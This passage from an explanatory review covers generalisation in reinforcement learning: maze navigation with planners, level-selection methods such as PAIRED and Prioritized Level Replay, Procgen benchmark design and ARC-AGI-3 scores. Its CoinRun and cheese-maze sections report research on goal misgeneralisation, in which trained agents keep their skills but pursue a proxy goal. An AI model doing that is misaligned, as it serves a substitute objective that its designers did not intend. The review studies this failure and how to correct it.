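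Mazes remained hard even for the combined policy, which ran out of time in 19.1% of them. A robot that reacts only to what it currently senses has trouble driving away from the goal long enough to get around a wall. As remedies, Jestel and colleagues tried a recurrent layer, which gives the policy a memory, and directions to the next five half-metre segments of a route planned by the A* path-finding algorithm.

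All versions trained on all four generators. They also earned reward for progress along the planned route, whereas the earlier policies earned it for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal. This is why the version with neither remedy scores 90.2% here rather than 91.5%. The last two rows show a conventional controller that does not learn and follows the same planned route at a fixed top speed.

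| Version | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile-based | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.7 | 70.3 | 97.4 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Memory | 98.7 | 81.0 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Planner | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Planner and memory | 98.9 | 97.0 | 99.6 | 97.6 | 98.3 |
| Controller, 1 metre per second | 99.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 92.5 | 96.8 |
| Controller, 2 metres per second | 83.4 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 24.9 |

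Nearly all of the improvement came in mazes. Memory helped the robot get out of dead ends. On the real course, the policy with memory entered the first dead end only once, looked into another and then drove to the goal. The planner helped more than memory, and adding memory to it didn't help further.

With directions, the policy doesn't have to work out the layout. It only has to follow a route without crashing, which is much the same task on every kind of map. The slow controller did better than the policy with no planner, so having a route helped more than learning did. But learning made the robot faster. The policy with directions slowed down for tight turns and reached the goal in about half the slow controller's time, while the faster controller crashed on most maps.

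These results support planning if the robot has an accurate map for A* to search. They come from generators the policies had trained on, as does the combined policy's score.

### The coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, training on more levels eventually closed the performance gap between training levels and new ones. However, Cobbe and colleagues designed the game so that the coin always lies at the far right. An agent that learns to run to the right therefore earns the same reward in every level as one that learns to get the coin.

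Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of the two an agent learns. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, then moved the coin to a random place within reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one the designer rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as the sparse specialist's crashes in mazes.

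An ordinary score can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, an agent trained in the same way collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so its small advantage probably came from being better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned in place of the coin. Their training algorithm, PPO, trains a policy together with a value network that estimates future reward. The value network gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, about the same with or without a coin in view. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, whereas a policy that had learned to seek the wall would have stopped. The two networks had learned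 different substitutes for the goal, although they trained together on the same levels.

Agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze, then widened the area where it could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large.

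### Whatever the generator holds fixed

The same problem can arise with any feature that accompanies the goal in every layout the generator makes. A policy that follows the feature then earns the same reward as one that follows the goal. More layouts from the same generator would not change this, so which policy the agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour the feature over the goal when it is simpler or gives more frequent feedback.

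Suppose the toy maze generator always put the goal in the top-right square. It could make 54 layouts, and an agent that ignored the goal and went to that square would earn the full reward in all of them. If the goal were moved to a random square, the agent would still reach it in 38% of the mazes where the top-right square is open, because the goal would lie on its path.

Varying the goal's location doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't rely on location, but the goal's colour and shape always appeared together. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It isn't clear that this was a mistake, since the training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered.

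A fixed ratio between objects in the training levels can mislead an agent too. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

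Built-in symmetry can rule out some of these substitutes. "Go to the top-right corner" is not an equivariant rule, because on a map given a quarter turn clockwise it would have to become "go to the bottom-right corner". An equivariant agent needs something in the picture, such as the goal itself, to determine which corner it heads for. But if the goal is always in a corner during training, symmetry doesn't determine what the agent does when the goal is elsewhere. This may be why the symmetric network of Weissenbacher and colleagues performed much better in LavaCrossing when the goal was in a new corner than when it was in a random place.

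### Building layouts that expose a weakness

If a few unusual layouts can make such a difference, it makes sense to look for them. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed adapting the layouts to the agent as it learns. The simplest way would be to train a second program to build layouts where the agent earns as little as possible, but that program soon learns to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues use regret instead:

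regret = best achievable return in the layout − the agent's return.

Regret is high only in mazes that can be solved but that the agent does not solve well. It is zero in an impossible maze, because no other agent could do better, and close to zero in a maze the agent has mastered.

The best achievable return is usually unknown, so their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent to estimate it. Training repeats these steps:

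1. A builder network makes a maze by placing the start, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The main agent and the second agent each play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the second agent's best return minus the main agent's average return. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.5.
4. The main agent learns to reduce this number, while the builder and the second agent learn to increase it.

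Quicker solutions earn more, so the builder gains most from the easiest mazes that the second agent can solve and the main agent can't. As the main agent improves, the builder has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues proved that the main agent's worst-case regret is as low as any policy can achieve if the builder and the second agent jointly play as well as possible against it and it can't improve against them. But training several agents together may never reach such an equilibrium.

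The experiment compared PAIRED with random obstacle placement and with a builder that simply minimised the agent's return, testing the agents on mazes that a person had designed to be hard. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, with ten trials for each of five training runs.

| Training layouts | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest return | 10 | 0 |
| PAIRED | 40 | 18 |

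Agents trained with PAIRED failed more often than they succeeded, but agents trained on random layouts never succeeded. Randomly placed blocks very rarely form long corridors, whereas PAIRED's builder learned to make them without being given a definition of a maze.

### Replaying the most useful levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, took a simpler approach, known as PLR. It leaves the generator alone and changes only how often the agent plays each level:

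1. At the start of an episode, the program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one.
2. The agent plays the level and learns from it.
3. The program scores the level by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates.
4. It ranks all the levels so far by score and updates the chance of replaying each one.

The errors tend to be small on levels that the agent always solves, and on levels far beyond its ability, where it correctly expects to fail. They are largest on levels that it has begun to solve but can't yet solve reliably. The chance of replaying a level is

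P = (1 − ρ) P_S + ρ P_C.

Under P_S, the level with the k-th highest score gets a share proportional to (1/k)^(1/β). Under P_C, a level's share grows with the time since the agent last played it. On the Procgen benchmark, β and ρ were both 0.1, so the top level received 99.9% of P_S and the other levels were sampled almost entirely through P_C. Without P_C, most scores would go out of date as the agent changed. PLR improved results only when it used both P_S and P_C.

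With 200 training levels per Procgen game, PLR raised the average return on new levels by 28%, and by 76% when combined with a data augmentation method. In one set of grid mazes, an agent that used PLR on 6,000 levels did better on new levels than an agent trained on levels sampled at random from all four billion. The choice of levels can therefore matter more than their number. But in both cases, the test levels came from the same generators as the training levels.

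Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, made two changes to PLR. They scored levels by estimated regret, and they let the agent learn only from replayed levels. The agent still plays each new level once, but only so that the program can score it, because learning from random levels can draw the agent towards a policy that does well on typical layouts and badly on rare ones. With this restriction, an equilibrium again guarantees the lowest possible worst-case regret. The new version, Robust PLR, transferred better than both PLR and PAIRED to human-designed mazes and Formula 1 tracks.

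### From rare levels to missing ones

In principle, choosing levels by regret should also correct goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that runs past the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is not at the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) identifies when this correction happens.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the substitute goal instead of the intended one lowers the agent's return in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If α is 1% and training stops within 0.01 of the best return, the agent may have learned either goal.

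Now suppose training minimises worst-case regret. An ideal policy that can see the whole level has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst case is zero. An agent within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, however rare. It therefore does almost as well as possible on any mixture of those levels, including one where the coin is never at the end.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by training a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. When the program drew training levels at random, about 10% of them had to have the cheese somewhere else for the mouse to learn to pursue it. When the program chose levels by regret, 1% was enough.

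The strongest combination used exact regrets with ACCEL, a method that also makes small changes to the levels it has saved. It performed well in all three of the study's games, even when only one level in 100,000 could reveal the agent's mistake.

If the generator produces no such levels, choosing levels by regret can't help, because there are none to choose. The researchers solved this by letting ACCEL's edits move the cheese. A designer who relies on this method must therefore make sure that either the generator or the edits can vary the relevant feature, even if they rarely do.

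### When regret estimates mislead

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate exact regrets because their mazes were simple enough for a separate algorithm to solve. In most games, the program has to estimate the best achievable return. A common estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. If the agent has never solved a maze, its best return and its current return are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero, even if a good player could earn 0.7.

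This happened in the paper's version of Keys and Chests. Chests were rare in the levels that could correct the agent, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by chance, and the program underestimated the return possible in those levels. ACCEL then did worse than drawing levels at random.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found similar problems in a robot navigation task. All the methods of choosing levels did about equally well on average, but on the hardest levels the best results came from a score called learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. A method with perfect knowledge of regret did just as well, so the researchers blame poor estimates of regret, not the idea of using it.

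The researchers' perfect version worked only because it drew from solvable levels. It scored each level by the agent's failure rate, which equals regret when success is possible. An impossible level has a 100% failure rate but no regret, so when they allowed such levels, the program prioritized them and the agent did badly.

### Choosing kitchens for two cooks

Cooperative games complicate the choice, because the agent's return also depends on its partner. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge is a benchmark that tests agents with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens. Cross-Environment Cooperation trains agents on randomly drawn kitchens. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* describes a method that picks kitchens to suit the agent, based on low return rather than high regret.

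The agent's partners are copies of itself from earlier in training. For each partner, the program keeps a list of the 1,000 kitchens where the pair has earned the lowest returns. It is most likely to choose the partner whose list has the lowest return, and the agent then practises with that partner in kitchens from the list.

The test paired agents with a program that imitates human play, in five kitchens outside the training set. The new method scored higher in all five than random selection and two regret-based methods, Robust PLR and MAESTRO, the latter designed for competitive games. With 20 human partners, it did best in all but the hardest kitchen. When the trained agents played with one another, both regret-based methods did worse than random selection.

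The researchers conclude that regret suits competition better than cooperation, because it doesn't measure how well two players work together. But both regret-based methods estimated regret from errors in the agent's value predictions. MAESTRO's list filled with easy kitchens as training went on, although true regret would normally be low in kitchens the agent had mastered. The poor results may therefore reflect a bad estimate, as in the navigation task.

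Low return has its own drawback, since it doesn't show whether a kitchen is one the agent is ready to learn or one that is far too hard. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to try another measure.

### Levels inside a learned model

All of these methods need a simulator that can produce levels on demand. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulator with a model learned from recordings. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps of expert, mediocre and random play on 200 levels. They trained a network to predict the next frame, then trained an agent entirely on the network's predictions. A version of PLR chose the starting frame and the number of steps to predict.

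The agent scored 5.41 on new Maze levels, compared with 4.62 when the starting pictures and the number of steps were random, and 3.92 when the number of steps was fixed. The best of six methods that learned directly from the recordings scored 4.32. The full method also came first in the other six games. Choosing what to practise can therefore help even when the levels are imaginary, though each training run took about four days on one graphics card.

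The test levels again came from the same generators as the recorded ones, so the experiment didn't test whether imagined levels prepare an agent for layouts those generators wouldn't make. In CoinRun, one of the seven games, every recorded coin lay at the end of the level, so the imagined coins presumably did too.

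## How benchmark design changes the generalisation that is measured

How general an agent appears depends on how the test layouts differ from the training layouts, which the benchmark's designer chooses. CoinRun agents solve almost all new levels from the generator they trained on, but run past the coin when it is moved. DT-Net, a recurrent network, can solve mazes far larger than those it trained on, but fails on some small ones when the start is not at a dead end.

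### Procgen's sixteen games

Many of the results in earlier sections come from the Procgen benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues built it because earlier studies of generalisation had used too few environments to support broad conclusions. It contains 16 games in the style of old Atari games, including CoinRun, Maze and Chaser. In each game, a seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the game and picks one of 15 actions.

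To measure generalisation, a researcher trains an agent on a fixed set of levels from one game, then tests it on the game's full distribution of levels without further training. The benchmark has two standard settings:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| Graphics processor time per game | about 3 hours | about 24 hours |

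The games award points on different scales, so Cobbe and colleagues convert each average return R to a normalised score,

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min and R_max are roughly the lowest and highest returns possible in that game. If these were 5 and 10, a return of 8 would give a score of 0.6. The benchmark's overall result is the mean of the 16 scores.

Researchers still use this protocol. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, trained a new version of Q-learning on 200 levels per game and compared it with published results for PPO. They summarised the test scores in three ways:

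| Summary | PPO | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Mean of the middle half of the scores | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The new method is barely ahead on the median but leads by 44% on the mean of the middle half of scores. The gains came mainly from games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot, while Maze, Heist and Chaser remained hard. A reader interested in new maze layouts would learn more from those three games than from any of the averages.

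### More levels, smaller gap

Cobbe and colleagues also measured how the generalisation gap depends on the number of training levels. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms.

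"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" sets the standard number of training levels at 500 because agents begin to generalise at around that number. The same algorithm would look much worse in a benchmark with 100 training levels and much better in one with 100,000. The number of training levels also affects comparisons between methods. Equivariant MuZero's lead was clearest with five training maps and shrank with more, so a benchmark with hundreds of levels will probably show less benefit from symmetry than one with a handful.

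A small gap can also result from a weak agent. Cobbe and colleagues found that in some games the gap was small only because the agent did badly on both training and test levels. In their tests, a small network that researchers often use for Atari games almost completely failed to learn. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels.

### The same levels in the same order

Before benchmarks like Procgen, researchers mostly tested agents on Atari games, where an agent meets nearly the same situations in every episode. To find out what such testing can miss, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in their games. Every episode began on the first level, and the agent advanced one level at a time until it failed and the episode ended.

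In most games, the agents learned to complete the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues then drew the sequence of levels at random, the agents showed almost no skill, because they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game's levels in general.

The fixed order also limited the variety of levels the agents met. An agent that completes each level 80% of the time will reach the twentieth level in only 1.4% of episodes. The first five levels will make up two-thirds of all the levels it plays, so a game with unlimited levels provides little more variety than a game with five.

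### What a seed can't control

Because Procgen's seeds are arbitrary labels, researchers can choose how many levels an agent trains on but not how the test levels differ from the training levels. Kirk and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to study any particular kind of generalisation. For example, if researchers wanted to find out whether an agent copes with longer corridors, they would have to label the generated levels by hand or take the generator apart.

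When training and test layouts are split at random, the overall test score can hide whether an agent has mastered the symmetry. Suppose a researcher trains agents on 105 of the toy maze generator's 420 layouts, chosen at random, and tests them on the other 315. On average, 58% of the test layouts will be rotated copies of training layouts, and 42% will belong to orbits that are not in the training set. An agent that has mastered the symmetry might solve all the rotated copies and half of the others, while one that has not might solve 79% of each group, so both would score 79% overall.

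When a generator can produce a very large number of layouts, random seeds rarely yield rotated copies of the training layouts, so these copies hardly affect the score. The test then measures almost only performance on new arrangements, which the symmetry guarantee doesn't cover.

Kirk and colleagues recommend environments in which the researcher can set the important factors directly. In a maze, these might be the width and the share of walls that the generator removes to create loops. Suppose an agent trains on loop-free mazes from 9 to 15 squares wide, and on mazes 9 squares wide with up to 20% of their walls removed. The researcher can then choose tests that differ from training in known ways:

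| Width of test maze | Walls removed | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | None | Interpolation, within the training range |
| 15 | 20% | A new combination of familiar values |
| 25 | None | Extrapolation in width |
| 25 | 40% | Extrapolation in both factors |

If the agent passes the first and third tests but fails the second and fourth, it can handle wide mazes without loops but not wide mazes with loops, even though it trained on loops in narrow mazes. A score averaged over random seeds would not reveal this.

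Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest for factors with a natural order, such as width, and extrapolation to be hardest for factors without one, such as obstacle type. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to succeed on entirely unfamiliar values, such as a kind of obstacle that never appeared in training, so they think an agent needs some prior knowledge or the ability to adapt as it plays. An equivariant network has built-in prior knowledge about the map's orientation, but not about other factors such as width.

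### The argument for random levels

Procgen predates this criticism, but Cobbe and colleagues' reasons for its design partly answer it. They wanted agents to cope with all of the generator's variation at once. A researcher who selects a few factors tests only the differences that seemed important in advance. The 16 games also make a result less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one environment.

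An earlier benchmark divided the human-designed levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets, but agents struggled to generalise from so few levels, and progress was hard to measure. Kirk and colleagues accept that researchers will need generators to get enough variety. They also acknowledge that, with flexible benchmarks, researchers may test their methods in slightly different ways that favour one method over another. Procgen's fixed settings reduce this problem.

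Randomly generated levels test generalisation only across the factors that the generator varies. Testing on more held-out CoinRun seeds could not have shown that agents were ignoring the coin, because the generator always put it at the end of the level. Choosing test levels from a list of factors to vary would have helped only if the list had included the coin's position.

Random seeds are therefore a reasonable way to compare methods overall, while controlled factors are better for explaining why a method succeeds or fails. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the two. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify parts of a level exactly and let a generator fill in the rest.

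### Buildings that differ in known ways

Some newer benchmarks separate the kinds of change an agent has to handle. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated heating and cooling systems, where the agent adjusts controls such as airflow and air temperature. The agent loses reward when rooms stray from their target temperature and, in some tasks, when it uses energy.

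Their generators produced 6,000 buildings, 1,000 for each of six types, from single-zone houses to medium-sized offices. The buildings vary in features such as size, insulation and the area of their windows. The benchmark has four kinds of test:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The goal | The target temperature starts to depend on when people are in the building |
| The building's behaviour | The agent moves to an office with a different climate and insulation |
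| The controls | An agent that controlled only air flow must now control air temperature too |
| The type of building | An agent that trained on shops must run a warehouse |

In the first experiment, on new buildings of a familiar type, Taboga and colleagues compared three kinds of PPO agent on 100 test houses. Specialists, each trained on the house it was tested in, did best by a wide margin. The other two kinds trained on many different houses, and the kind that also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction, did better than the kind that didn't. In contextual MDP terms, an agent given these facts observes part of its context.

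All the agents usually kept the temperature near its target, but those that had trained on other houses failed in a few of the test houses. An average over the 100 houses would have made these failures easy to miss. The benchmark's design rules out a new goal or new controls as the cause, but it doesn't show which feature of the house was responsible, because several vary together.

### Games with different rules

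In Procgen, the levels of a game differ but its rules stay the same. *PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to test agents on different rules as well. It runs more than 2,500 games that people wrote in PuzzleScript, a language for designing puzzles on a grid. Researchers can also write new games in PuzzleScript, or have a program generate them, so they can keep testing agents on unfamiliar games.

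A PuzzleScript rule describes how a small pattern of objects changes. One rule is enough for the box-pushing game Sokoban: if a player moves towards a crate in the next square, the crate moves the same way. The engine creates four versions of each rule, one for each direction, unless the designer restricts it to certain directions. A player can therefore push crates in any direction, while a rule for gravity has to specify "down".

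This could make the benchmark useful for studying symmetry, because the game files show which rules break it. A researcher could test equivariant agents separately on games with and without direction-specific rules. The division would be imperfect because the engine applies the four versions of a rule one after another, and their order may affect the result.

Earle and colleagues' first experiments instead compared search, reinforcement learning and language models on a small selection of games. Breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences of moves before any longer ones, solved every level in half of the games. It had an exact copy of each game to plan with and could examine up to a million positions.

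The reinforcement learning agents were less successful, partly because their reward could mislead them. In the platform game Atlas Shrank, they earned reward for getting closer to a door, so they could end up directly below it, several floors down. Each agent trained on the levels of a single game, so the results show how well it learned that game rather than how well it would handle new rules. The language models also did poorly, but they had no memory of their earlier moves. Earle and colleagues note that newer models still need testing.

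### Memory and scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of hand-designed games without instructions, so the player has to explore, discover the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark measures how few actions an agent needs as well as whether it succeeds. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

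When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives May scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, a model had scored 100%, but the scores depended heavily on the software that connected the model to the game.

ARC Prize uses two versions of this software. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard version carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other version, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives scores for three OpenAI models.

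| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 100% score appears in ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't separate the two set-ups. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this score required the adapter. The 70.3% figure is ARC Prize's, as reported by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

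OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would therefore confuse the effect of a better model with that of a better memory. On the standard set-up alone, the score still rose eightfold between the two models.

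The set-up also changed how much GPT-6 Astra benefited from more reasoning. In the standard set-up, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, while its scores with the adapter never fell below 96.7%. With the adapter and the most reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard set-up compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory tools its developer designed for it. Neither score is a definitive measure of how well the model generalises.

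An agent can also build its own memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an openly available language model on a single graphics processor. The system tests ideas about a game's rules with short series of moves, then saves to files the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

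These results support the view that new situations call for exploration, memory and planning. They don't show whether built-in symmetry helps, because the systems tested are general-purpose language models, not equivariant agents, and their design doesn't guarantee that they would play a rotated game as well as the original. The models have also trained on vast amounts of other material, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of an agent that has seen only a few hundred mazes.

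A language model may also avoid the problem by writing a program. When a separate trial let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a route-finder for a maze-like game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. A correct route-finder works on any arrangement of walls in any orientation, even if the network that wrote it has no built-in symmetry.

### Crossing symmetry with variety

To find out whether varied training can replace symmetry on new layouts, a researcher would have to vary both in the same experiment. Mazes would suit this well, and the experiment could work as follows:

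1. Choose five generators that make clearly different kinds of map, such as loop-free mazes, scattered obstacles and rooms with doorways. Reserve one of them for testing.
2. Prepare training sets of 8, 200 and 10,000 layouts, taken from one, two or four of the remaining generators. Keep the total the same when the number of generators changes, so that the effects of number and variety stay separate.
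3. Train three agents on each set: a plain one, a plain one with augmentation, and an equivariant one. Give them the same learning algorithm, the same number of training steps and networks of similar size. Let all of them see the whole map, so that turning it is a correct symmetry.
4. Test every agent on training layouts with a new start, turned copies of training layouts, new layouts from the same generators, and layouts from the reserved generator.
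5. Divide the return on each test layout by the best possible return, which a shortest-path algorithm can calculate. This prevents a set of mazes with longer routes from looking harder than it is.

The new layouts in step 4 must not include rotated copies of training layouts. A program can check this by writing each layout as a string in all four orientations and keeping the string that comes first alphabetically. Two layouts are rotated copies of each other exactly when their kept strings match.

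Each of the following comparisons would answer a different question:

| Comparison | Test layouts | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant and plain agents | Turned copies | How many training layouts does a plain agent need to match the symmetry guarantee? |
| Equivariant and augmented agents | New, same generators | Does building the symmetry in help more than training on turned copies? |
| One and four training generators | Reserved generator | How far does variety carry beyond the training generators? |
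| The equivariant agent's lead with one and four generators | Reserved generator | Does symmetry still help when training is varied? |

The design also includes a check for programming errors. Apart from chance, the equivariant agent should do exactly as well on rotated copies of the training layouts as on the originals, given the same starts. If it doesn't, something in the agent or the environment breaks the symmetry.

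Three set sizes, three numbers of generators and three agents make 27 combinations. Running each combination with five random seeds, and holding out each generator in turn, would take 675 training runs. If a run took three hours on a graphics processor, as it does for an easy Procgen game, the experiment would need about 2,000 hours. Testing every agent with and without a planner would include the third view and double the number of runs.

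Earlier studies cover parts of this design. Equivariant MuZero's three test sets separate rotated maps from different maps, but the experiment did not vary the number of generators. The robot navigation study tested policies across four generators, but none of the policies was equivariant. The robot-arm study compared exact rotations with random variety, also without an equivariant network. The three studies used different tasks and learning methods, so combining their results cannot show how symmetry and variety interact.
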